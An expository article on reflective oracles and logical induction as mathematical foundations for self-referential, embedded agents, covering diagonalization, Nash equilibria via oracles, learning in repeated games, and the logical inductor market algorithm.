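# Reflective Oracles and Logical Induction as Foundations for Self-Referential Agents

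## Why predicting oneself leads to contradiction

Reflective oracles and logical induction are two mathematical constructions for agents that must reason about programs like themselves. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed both with collaborators. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted a basis for game theory in which the players are ordinary parts of the world. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wanted a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, including statements about what a long-running program will output and about the probabilities themselves.

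Both groups were concerned with the same problem. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about has to predict itself and other agents that are predicting it. If all these predictions are definite and everyone acts on them, some can be forced to be wrong.

### Agents outside and inside their environment

Most formal theories of rational choice avoid the problem by putting the agent outside the world. The standard example is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step, AIXI sends an action to an environment and gets back an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the environments that some program could simulate, and a program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). AIXI drops the programs inconsistent with what it has observed and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the rest.

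Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons while nothing in the game can directly alter the player's brain. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, but no program computes AIXI, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains an AIXI agent.

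An embedded agent is part of the environment it models and acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes such an agent as lacking clean input and output channels, smaller than its environment, made of the same stuff, and able to reason about and modify itself. The world it models includes its own choice and any copies or models of it that exist elsewhere. This doesn't prove that AIXI would do badly in a world containing agents like itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI's predictions lose only a bounded amount to those of any computable predictor, whatever the environment. But the known results about how well it *acts* assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

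Researchers in multi-agent learning are still working on this question. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) criticize standard reinforcement learning (training by reward) for treating the agent as decoupled from its environment. Their agents hold beliefs about a "universe" that includes the agent's own policy, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. They describe the difficulty as an infinite regress, in which I predict you, taking into account that you are predicting me while I predict you, and so on.

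### Two programs that can read each other

In the game of Matching Pennies two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the first player wins a dollar, and if they differ, the second does. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a version in which both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. (Two programs really can contain each other's text. A standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees it.)

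Suppose each player uses the code to predict the other perfectly. A deterministic program makes one choice from a given starting state, so the outcome must be one of four pairs of choices. In each pair, one player loses. But a player that predicted its opponent correctly would have won, because every choice has a winning reply. So none of the four pairs can be the outcome.

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) reduces the same clash to two equations. The trader's position *a* and the market's next price move *d* are each +1 or −1, depending on direction. A trader who always bets on the correct direction requires *a* = *d*, and a market that always moves against the trader requires *d* = −*a*. Together these equations give *a* = −*a*, which is false for both +1 and −1.

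The obvious way for a program to predict its opponent is to run the opponent's code. If both players do this, the first runs the second's code, which runs the first's, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses a move. A time limit would break the loop, but Svozil notes that at least one side would then have to give up perfect prediction. Fallenstein and colleagues quote a 1987 passage in which the game theorist Ken Binmore says that a universal Turing machine can predict its opponents, but cannot do so perfectly while also taking part in the game.

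The endless loop and the contradiction are separate problems. If the rules change so that both players win when the coins match, heads-heads and tails-tails are both consistent outcomes, but two players that simulate each other still never halt. A better method than simulation can avoid this loop. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, Barász, Christiano and colleagues proved that two such programs do cooperate. They used Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. The method doesn't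 help in Matching Pennies, because that game has no consistent pair of choices to prove.

### Why more computing power does not help

The contradiction comes from diagonalization, which means building a program or sentence that does the opposite of whatever a predictor predicts of it. Svozil gives a short construction. Let F be any program that reads a string of bits, always halts, and returns a guess at the next bit. Let the first bit of a sequence be 1 minus F's guess from the empty string, and let each later bit be 1 minus F's guess from the bits so far. F is then wrong at every step. The sequence is computable, since a program only has to run F and flip the answer. Every such predictor has a sequence that it always gets wrong, but another predictor may get that same sequence entirely right.

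A single agent is enough to produce the contradiction. Let M be a program that looks up the prediction of its own output, 0 or 1, and returns the other value. If M can consult the predictor and always gets a definite answer, the prediction about M is wrong, regardless of speed or memory.

Even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program eventually stops, does not escape the contradiction. We need two definitions to describe its power precisely. A number is *computable* if some program, given any n, returns a fraction within 2^(−n) of it. For example, π is computable because a program can calculate it to any required accuracy, such as thirty correct decimal places. A function is computable if a single program can approximate its value in this way at every input.

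A function is *limit-computable* if a program can produce successive guesses that approach the right value, even if there is no way to know how close the current guess is. An example is the function that equals 1 for programs that eventually stop and 0 for programs that run forever. A procedure can start with the guess 0, run the program step by step, and change the guess to 1 if the program stops. The guess changes at most once, so it always settles on the right value. But if the program runs forever, the procedure never confirms that 0 is correct, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program computes this function outright. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a limit-computing program as an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any point to take its current answer. That answer will be close to the right value if the program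 has run long enough.

If both Matching Pennies players have a halting oracle, each can predict any ordinary program by asking whether it halts and, if it does, running it. But they can't predict each other this way, because both players use the oracle, and it only answers questions about programs that don't. A second oracle could answer questions about machines that use the first, but players who use the second oracle would again be outside its range. Demski and Garrabrant describe the result as a hierarchy in which each type of machine has answers about the types below it but not about its own.

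Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, finds the same regress in the theory of prediction. For any deterministic oracle, the predictions of the best predictor for the hypotheses that the oracle makes available are limit-computable with that oracle but not computable with it. A stronger oracle makes these predictions computable, but it also enlarges the set of hypotheses, and the best predictor for the larger set is again not computable with the stronger oracle. AIXI's difficulty with agents like itself is the first case of this regress. Because the result covers only deterministic oracles, it leaves open whether an oracle that sometimes answers at random could avoid the problem.

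### Uncertainty about a program one already knows

The discussion so far has assumed unlimited computing time. Limiting it creates a different problem that people often confuse with self-reference: logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer whose program is known. An observer may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and they have not worked it out. Reasoning alone could settle the digit but not the coin toss, so only the digit is a case of purely logical uncertainty.

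A digit of π stays the same whatever anyone predicts. Demski and Garrabrant give an example where the prediction changes the outcome. Someone has to map the final route of a road still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and then deliberately build a different route. Unlimited time would be enough to calculate the digit, but it would not help the mapmaker, because the builders would depart from any map they were shown.

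Before anyone calculates the 87,653rd digit of π, a sensible probability that it is a 7 is about 10 percent. Ordinary probability theory forbids that number, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The claim that the digit is a 7 must then be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives the denial probability 1 and the claim probability 0. The theory therefore allows only 0 or 1, and the agent has to finish the calculation to learn which is correct. In effect, the theory assumes that the agent knows every consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

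Garrabrant and colleagues trace awareness of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. A natural repair, explored by Ian Hacking and Paul Christiano among others, is to relax the law until someone has proved that A implies B. This permits both 10 percent and 90 percent, but gives no way to choose between them before the proof arrives.

Time is the only obstacle for a single digit, but arithmetic as a whole is harder, as *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows. The paper starts from Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework, which gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. The paper then weakens the framework so that it depends on what the axioms prove. This makes the probabilities definable, but still no program can compute them.

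An agent that runs on a computer must therefore hold beliefs about arithmetic that break the laws of probability somewhere, and a theory of logical uncertainty needs a standard for which imperfect beliefs are good. According to Demski and Garrabrant, if an agent starts from a computable distribution and updates on each new proof, its beliefs swing wildly instead of approaching reasonable estimates.

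An embedded agent can face both problems with a single opponent. The proof-searching programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma either find a proof within the time allowed or fail to. But Levine observes that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence about what that program will do before the agent has found a proof, and the program may be reading the agent's code in the meantime.

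### Probabilities and fixed points

Both remedies begin by letting the prediction be a probability instead of a yes or a no. Let *p* be the predicted probability that M, the program that does the opposite of its prediction, outputs 1, and let *f*(*p*) be the actual probability that M outputs 1 after reacting to *p*. The prediction is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*, in which case *p* is called a fixed point of *f*. With yes-or-no predictions, *p* can only be 0 or 1, and M turns each into the other, so no fixed point exists. Now let *p* be any number from 0 to 1, and let M output 1 with probability *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. The prediction 1/2 is correct, because M reacts to it by outputting 1 half of the time.

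The same holds for every continuous function from this interval into itself. The difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is zero or more at *p* = 0 and zero or less at *p* = 1, so by continuity it equals zero somewhere in the interval. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to any finite number of predictions that depend on one another.

But the argument needs continuity. Suppose M always outputs 1 when *p* is below 1/2 and always outputs 0 otherwise. The function from *p* to M's probability of outputting 1 then jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2, so it has no fixed point. An agent that maximizes its winnings behaves this way. In Matching Pennies, if the first player will play heads with probability 0.49, the second does best to play heads every time, but at 0.51 it does best to play tails every time. Using probabilities therefore does not remove the contradiction unless the remedy also deals with the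 jump.

Classical game theory fills the gap by letting players choose at random. At exactly *p* = 1/2, both replies earn the same, so a player loses nothing by choosing between them with any odds. The function now takes every value from 0 to 1 at that point, including 1/2. Each player tosses a fair coin and knows the other's odds exactly. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. The drawback is that the players now predict each other's odds and no longer each other's moves. Fallenstein and colleagues have a different objection, which is that the theory has to list the players separately from the rest of the world and treat them as special objects.

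Reflective oracles move the randomness into an oracle that the players share. A program can only query whether *p* is above or below some threshold, and when the two are equal the oracle may answer at random. M therefore can't react sharply at the one point where doing so would cause a contradiction. To prove that such an oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues apply a fixed-point theorem for filled-in functions to all programs at once. Logical induction prevents the jump from arising. Its probabilities act as prices in a market where traders' bets must vary continuously with the prices, so a small enough change in a price makes only a small change in a bet.

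## Reflective oracles: consistent prediction among agents of equal power

A reflective oracle answers one kind of question: does machine M return 1 with probability above *t*? M can be any program that flips coins and sends questions to the same oracle, and the threshold *t* can be any fraction from 0 to 1. For machines that halt with probability 1 and return either 0 or 1, Fallenstein and colleagues place two conditions on the answer:

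- If M returns 1 with probability greater than *t*, the oracle answers 1, meaning yes.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than *t*, the oracle answers 0, meaning no.

When the probability equals *t*, the oracle may give either answer, with any odds. Separate calls are independent, even when the question is the same. An oracle therefore amounts to a table that lists, for each pair of M and *t*, the probability that it answers 1.

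A program can use these answers to find M's probability without running M. It queries the oracle at 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on, halving the remaining range each time.

### The liar machine

With the oracle, the program that does the opposite of its prediction is M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), where O(M, 0.5) is the oracle's answer about M at the threshold 0.5. If this answer is 1 with probability *r*, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − *r*.

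If *r* were below 1/2, M would return 1 more than half of the time. The first condition would then require the oracle to answer 1 every time, so *r* would be 1. If *r* were above 1/2, M would return 1 less than half of the time, and by the second condition *r* would be 0. Both cases are contradictions, so *r* must be 1/2. As Leike and colleagues point out, every reflective oracle must answer this question with 0 or 1 with equal probability.

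The oracle must answer 1 for every threshold below 1/2 and 0 for every threshold above it, so other programs can still learn that M behaves like a fair coin, though they cannot predict its output on any particular run.

A more elaborate machine also fails to contradict the oracle. Suppose M queries the oracle 1,001 times on the same question and returns the opposite of the majority answer. A machine that has only samples of the oracle's answers cannot respond to the exact value of *r*, so M's probability of returning 1 still changes continuously, from 1 at *r* = 0 to 0 at *r* = 1, and must pass through 1/2.

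Fallenstein and colleagues extend the conditions to machines that may never halt. The oracle must answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability above *t*, and 0 if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − *t*. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.2, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.2 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but it can give either answer for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5. In effect, it can assign the 0.3 probability of never halting to either output.

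*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Eisenstat, 2017) uses this freedom to convert every such machine into one that halts with probability 1, without lowering the probability of either output. A single oracle machine can run through a complete list of these converted machines. Diagonalization rules out such a list for ordinary programs that always halt, but not for these machines. Let *f*(*i*, *n*) be the probability that the *i*-th machine returns 1 on input *n*. The function 1 − *f*(*n*, *n*) must appear on the list, say in place *i*. Then *f*(*i*, *i*) = 1 − *f*(*i*, *i*), which gives *f*(*i*, *i*) = 1/2 rather than a contradiction.

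### Why such an oracle exists

An oracle must be right about all machines at once, including machines that query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. This theorem extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that return a set of permitted values instead of a single value.

The proof starts from two tables of guesses. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the other gives the probability that each machine returns 1. A rule then determines which revised tables are acceptable given these guesses.

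The rule for revising the oracle's probabilities follows the definition. The revised probability must be 1 if the guess for M is above *t* and 0 if the guess is below *t*. If the guess equals *t*, the revised probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

The rule assigns each machine a probability based on its next step. A machine that halts now with output 1 gets probability 1, and one that halts with output 0 gets probability 0. If a machine M only moves to a new state, the proof treats that state as a separate machine and gives M the guess for that machine. If M flips a coin or queries the oracle, it gets the average of the guesses for the two next states, weighted by the probabilities of the coin flip or the oracle's answer.

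A pair of tables that is an acceptable response to itself is a fixed point and describes a reflective oracle. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if, roughly, mixtures and limits of acceptable responses are also acceptable. The rule meets these conditions because it permits every value from 0 to 1 where the odds would otherwise jump. Since there are infinitely many machines, the proof needs the infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, which Ky Fan published in 1952.

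This argument gives no way to find the tables. Fallenstein and colleagues provide one for a finite set of *n* questions, as long as the machines involved only ask questions from the set and each asks at most *B* questions. They translate the problem into a game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players, and any Nash equilibrium gives suitable odds.

### An agent that makes one query

A reflective oracle lets an agent choose well without simulating anyone. Let A be an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, in a world described by a program. Let W(*a*) be a machine that computes what would happen if A's output were *a* and everything else ran as usual. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that A has this machine, so they do not explain how an agent would learn what its actions cause.

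Put the agent's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and define a machine E that runs W(1) and W(0) and returns 1 with probability

(utility of W(1) − utility of W(0) + 1) / 2.

E returns 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent is then A = O(E, 1/2). It queries the oracle on whether E is more likely than not to return 1, and takes the action that matches the answer.

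Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities 1 and 0.75. E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. If both actions paid $20, E would return 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and the oracle could answer either way, but both actions would be equally good.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that A maximizes expected utility if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions on this question. The agent therefore follows causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal consequences. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) instead uses reflective oracles to build evidential agents.

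Mutual simulation no longer loops endlessly because the agent never runs E. It sends E's code to the oracle, receives one answer and halts, so any program that simulates the agent can finish too. An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on.

### Nash equilibrium and Matching Pennies

The same construction works with several agents. Each agent *i* has its own machine E*ᵢ*, which compares that agent's two actions while the other agents run as usual. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' probabilities of choosing 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its conditions on the questions about these machines at threshold 1/2. For every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. This answers their complaint about classical game theory, because each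 agent treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment and the randomness in their play comes from the oracle.

In Matching Pennies, let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. The first player chooses heads with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. The first player wins if the coins match, so heads wins with probability *q* and tails with probability 1 − *q*. E₁ therefore returns 1 with probability (*q* − (1 − *q*) + 1)/2, which equals *q*. The second player wins if the coins differ, so by the same calculation E₂ returns 1 with probability 1 − *p*.

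If *q* were above 1/2, the oracle's answers would make the first player always choose heads, so *p* would be 1. E₂ would then return 1 with probability 0, so the second player would always choose tails and *q* would be 0, a contradiction. If *q* were below 1/2, the same steps would give *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, which is also a contradiction. So *q* must be 1/2. The second player mixes heads and tails only if E₂ returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which requires *p* = 1/2.

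With a reflective oracle, exactly one pair of probabilities is consistent in this game, whereas two deterministic programs had no consistent pair of choices. Either player can use the oracle to confirm that the other chooses each option with probability 1/2, but this gives no advantage because the other's actual choice comes from an independent call.

### When several answers are consistent

In the version where both players win if the coins match, E₁ still returns 1 with probability *q*, but E₂ returns 1 with probability *p*. If *q* is above 1/2, then *p* is 1, which makes *q* 1 too. If *q* is below 1/2, both are 0. If *q* is 1/2, *p* must also be 1/2. The game therefore has three solutions: both players always choose heads, both always choose tails, or each tosses a fair coin.

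The third solution is worse for both players, who win only half of the time. It still satisfies the definition, which doesn't determine which of the three solutions a given oracle will produce. The same problem arises with a single machine. The machine M = O(M, 0.5) returns whatever the oracle predicts, so it can return 1 always, never or half of the time without contradicting the oracle.

Classical game theory has the same gap, since it doesn't determine which equilibrium people will play. But the gap matters more in a theory of prediction. An agent that knows every program in the world, including its own, still can't deduce what will happen in the coordination game until it consults the oracle, because the programs don't determine the oracle's arbitrary choice.

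Some researchers have tried to narrow the choice of equilibrium. Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) introduces a refinement that attaches a utility function to each machine. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, one that can't be improved for one player without hurting another. Choosing a better equilibrium doesn't help Fallenstein and colleagues' agents in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

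### No program is a reflective oracle, but some programs approach one

Reflective oracles are uncomputable, meaning that no program can replace one. Suppose the oracle is asked, at threshold 1/2, about a program that makes no oracle calls. It must answer 1 if the program returns 1, and 0 if the program returns 0. If the program runs forever, either answer is allowed. A program that could replace the oracle would therefore always halt and would separate the programs that return 1 from those that return 0, which no program can do.

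Diagonalization shows that no such separator exists. Let D be a program that runs the separator on D's own code and returns the opposite of the result. D halts, so the separator should have given D's actual output, but it gave the other one. Adding coin flips to the separator doesn't help, because D can calculate the separator's odds to within 1/3 and act on those. The liar machine doesn't cause this contradiction because it gets a random answer from the oracle, while D would calculate the odds.

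This separation task is strictly easier than deciding which programs halt, as Jessica Taylor proves in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*. Leike and colleagues similarly prove that no single machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle, because the oracles' freedom to answer at random removes too much information.

They also prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. The program that approximates one numbers all possible questions. At stage *k*, it has a table that gives each of the first *k* questions a probability that is a multiple of 2^(−*k*). It runs the machines in those questions for *k* steps with this table as their oracle, stopping any machine that asks a question outside the table. It then checks whether the outputs so far violate one of the two conditions, which always takes finite time.

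If the table passes, the program looks for a slightly finer table with one more question, in which no earlier entry moves by more than 2^(−*k*−1). If no such table passes, the program goes back to an earlier stage and tries a different table. The search never runs out of tables to try, because Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists, and its rounded values pass at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the program revises each stage a finite number of times. Every entry therefore settles eventually, although nobody can tell whether its latest revision was the last.

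Some reflective oracles cannot be approached in this way. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) observe that an oracle can assign any odds to machines that never halt. Those odds can encode a sequence that no program approaches, and a reflective oracle with those odds still exists. No reflective oracle is computable, and only some are limit-computable. Limit-computability is also far from a practical method, since there is no bound on how long the search takes to get close.

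### Learning what the other players do

In the games above, agents can look up each other's exact odds, but players usually have to learn what their opponents do. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players in an infinitely repeated game who hold beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and play best responses. They proved that such players approach a Nash equilibrium if everyone's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they assign positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

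The difficulty is finding a large set of strategies for these beliefs to cover. If all players reason this way, their best responses must also belong to the set. Leike and colleagues give a small example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any belief about these strategies is also in the set. But if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response falls outside the set. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything it has beliefs about.

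Reflective oracles remove that requirement. For a fixed oracle, the class of strategies that some machine can compute with its help includes every ordinary computable strategy. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class also includes a strategy that can serve as a belief about an unknown opponent, because for each member of the class, it gives every course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. Best responses to this belief are in the class as well. An agent can estimate the value of each action, but if two values are exactly equal, calculation cannot confirm the tie. A single query to the oracle settles the choice, at random if necessary.

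The 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues introduced this solution. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, say that it did not fully formulate or prove the answer to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, and they supply the missing proof. In a known repeated game with computable payoffs, where players see each other's moves, play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. Bayesian reasoning does not require them to randomize, since some deterministic strategy is always a best response.

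Bayesian reasoning can fail when players don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two players who don't know that they are playing Matching Pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but each began with a strong belief that deviating from its own pattern would bring zero reward forever, so they never experiment and never discover that this belief is wrong.

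Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks one hypothesis about its environment at random, according to its current beliefs, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then picks again. The random picks make it explore. Wyeth and colleagues show that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing an approximate best response tends to 1 in any computable game. The players don't need to know the rules, or even that other players exist. With a limit-computable oracle, their strategies are also limit-computable. The guarantee covers only situations that arise, because the players may remain wrong about moves that nobody makes.

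### How the result avoids Nachbar's theorem

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for a broad range of repeated games, no class of strategies can have all four of these properties: players learn to predict each other, the class stays the same under simple changes such as swapping two actions, every player always has a nearly best response within the class, and the class is "pure". A class is pure if, for every randomizing strategy, it contains a deterministic strategy whose every move the randomizing one would make with at least some fixed probability.

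The oracle-based class has the first three properties but not purity. Wyeth and colleagues show this by diagonalization. They number all machines and define a strategy that, in round *t*, queries the oracle for the move machine *t* is more likely to make, then makes the opposite move. Every deterministic strategy in the class has some number *t*, and the new strategy is certain to differ from it in round *t*, so no deterministic strategy in the class matches the new one in every round.

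The strategies missing from this class are the ones that would cause trouble, such as a deterministic best response in Matching Pennies, which the opponent could learn and exploit. When two actions are equally good, agents in this class break the tie with the oracle's output, which may be random.

A 2001 theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young raises a harder question about the ties themselves. If a small random real number changes each payoff, two actions will almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players will almost never randomize, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so excludes such arbitrary changes. They add that the oracle can create exact ties through the probabilities it assigns to machines that never halt. This is a sound defence of their theorem, but it shows how much the equilibrium depends on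 the details of the oracle.

### Do all players have the same oracle?

All of these results assume that the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and write that it is "hard to see" how anyone could justify it.

Suppose that in the coordination game one player uses an oracle that selects heads and the other uses an oracle that selects tails. Both oracles are reflective, and each player is certain that the coins will match, yet they differ in every round. Separate oracles would do no harm in a single round of Matching Pennies, because every reflective oracle gives the same even odds. The assumption of a common oracle matters most in games with several equilibria, where the oracle coordinates the players.

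Wyeth and colleagues offer partial replies. A single agent can reasonably use one oracle to model both itself and its environment, and they expect their convergence results to hold even if the real environment uses no oracle, as long as that environment is in the oracle-based class. They apply this to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, and show that the class contains such an agent. Meulemans and colleagues pursue the same aim with a different tool, the reflective universal inductor.

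The replies are more speculative for separate agents. People have limited computing power, so they must stop somewhere when they reason about each other's reasoning, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of where they stop. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might stop in the same place. This may be plausible for agents with a shared history or design, but it gives no reason to expect strangers or opponents to share an oracle.

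## Logical induction: beliefs that improve with time to think

A reflective oracle gives agents answers that no program can compute, whereas a logical inductor is an ordinary program that starts with poor answers and revises them day by day. Garrabrant and colleagues judge the program's probabilities by a betting standard, which requires that nobody with limited computing time can make unlimited money by betting against them.

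### A market in sentences

A *deductive process* is a program that gradually lists theorems. On each day *n* it has a finite list Dₙ of the sentences proved so far, and it never removes an entry. In the main example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

On each day n, a second program, the market, gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. If the price is 0.7, anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents, and the market's probability for φ is 70 percent. The sentences can be claims about programs, such as Levine's example that an opponent in a game will cooperate.

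Each day, a trader submits a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day's and returns how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The formula must be continuous in the prices, and the trader must write it in time polynomial in the day number *n*, so the time may grow like *n*² or *n*³ but not like 2ⁿ. For example, one trader buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other, profiting from any gap in price whatever φ means.

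### Exploitation and the Dutch book

Some sentences never receive a proof or a refutation, so their shares never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every possible "world". A world assigns true or false to every sentence, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings, over all days and worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

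Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked the $4.50 it spent over the first nine days. From day 10 onward every share is worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable, but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one set of shares is worth $10 in every remaining world.

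A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor for that deductive process.

The criterion relaxes an older argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti for the laws of probability. A person who assigns a 60 percent probability to rain and 60 percent to no rain would pay $1.20 for two bets that together return exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the axioms that the argument supports. Under one of them, every truth of propositional logic has probability 1, and some versions extend this to every logical truth.

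*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats an objection by the philosopher Ellery Eells. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who is ignorant of even one logical fact, so only a logically omniscient person is safe. The logical induction criterion only rules out bookmakers who find their bets by an efficient method and can keep winning without limit. A bookmaker can still make a guaranteed profit from a logical inductor, as long as such opportunities eventually run out.

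### Beliefs that run ahead of proof

Many properties follow from this criterion, usually because a market that lacked them would let some trader profit without limit. If the price of φ kept swinging from below 0.4 to above 0.6, a trader could buy one share whenever it was low and sell it whenever it was high, making at least 20 cents each time. So every price converges. By similar arguments, the price of every theorem tends to 1, the price of every refutable sentence tends to 0, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If the axioms leave a sentence undecided, its price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

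Getting theorems right eventually is easy, since a program could price every sentence at 0 and switch to 1 whenever a proof appeared. A logical inductor often gives a theorem a high price before a proof is found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes enormously longer on each larger input, and the axioms can't prove the general rule. Let the *n*th sentence say that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*. Each sentence is quick to write down, but proving it may require running the program to the end. If the prices kept falling well below 1, a trader could buy the sentences at those prices, wait for the proofs, and profit without limit. So the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* must tend to 1, however long the program takes to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking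 enough earlier ones.

When there is no pattern to find, the inductor learns the frequency. Let the *n*th sentence state that a particular digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows very fast with *n*. If no efficient method can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price on day *n* tends to 0.1, a sensible estimate that ordinary probability theory forbids.

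The halting problem has a similar partial answer. Given an efficiently generated list of programs that never halt, an inductor may never become certain that they don't halt, because the axioms may not prove it. But for any computable time limit, however fast it grows with *n*, the probability the inductor assigns on day *n* to the *n*th program halting within the limit tends to 0.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

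Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a logical inductor by giving a program that computes one. The program lists every pair of a Turing machine and a polynomial, and each pair represents a trader. On day *n*, it runs a trader's machine for the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the output is a valid trading formula, the program uses it; otherwise, the trader makes no trade. Every efficient trader appears on this list.

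The program then makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than the copy's budget in some world consistent with Dₙ. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so some copy has a budget large enough that its orders are never shrunk, and that copy exploits the market too.

The program then combines these copies into one large trader. The copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has weight 2^(−*k*−*b*), and trader *k* begins trading only on day *k*. The combined trader can lose at most $2, the sum of *b* × 2^(−*k*−*b*) over every *k* and *b*. If any copy could gain without limit, the combined trader would too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of those gains and lose at most $2 on the rest. The program therefore only has to defeat the combined trader to defeat every efficient trader.

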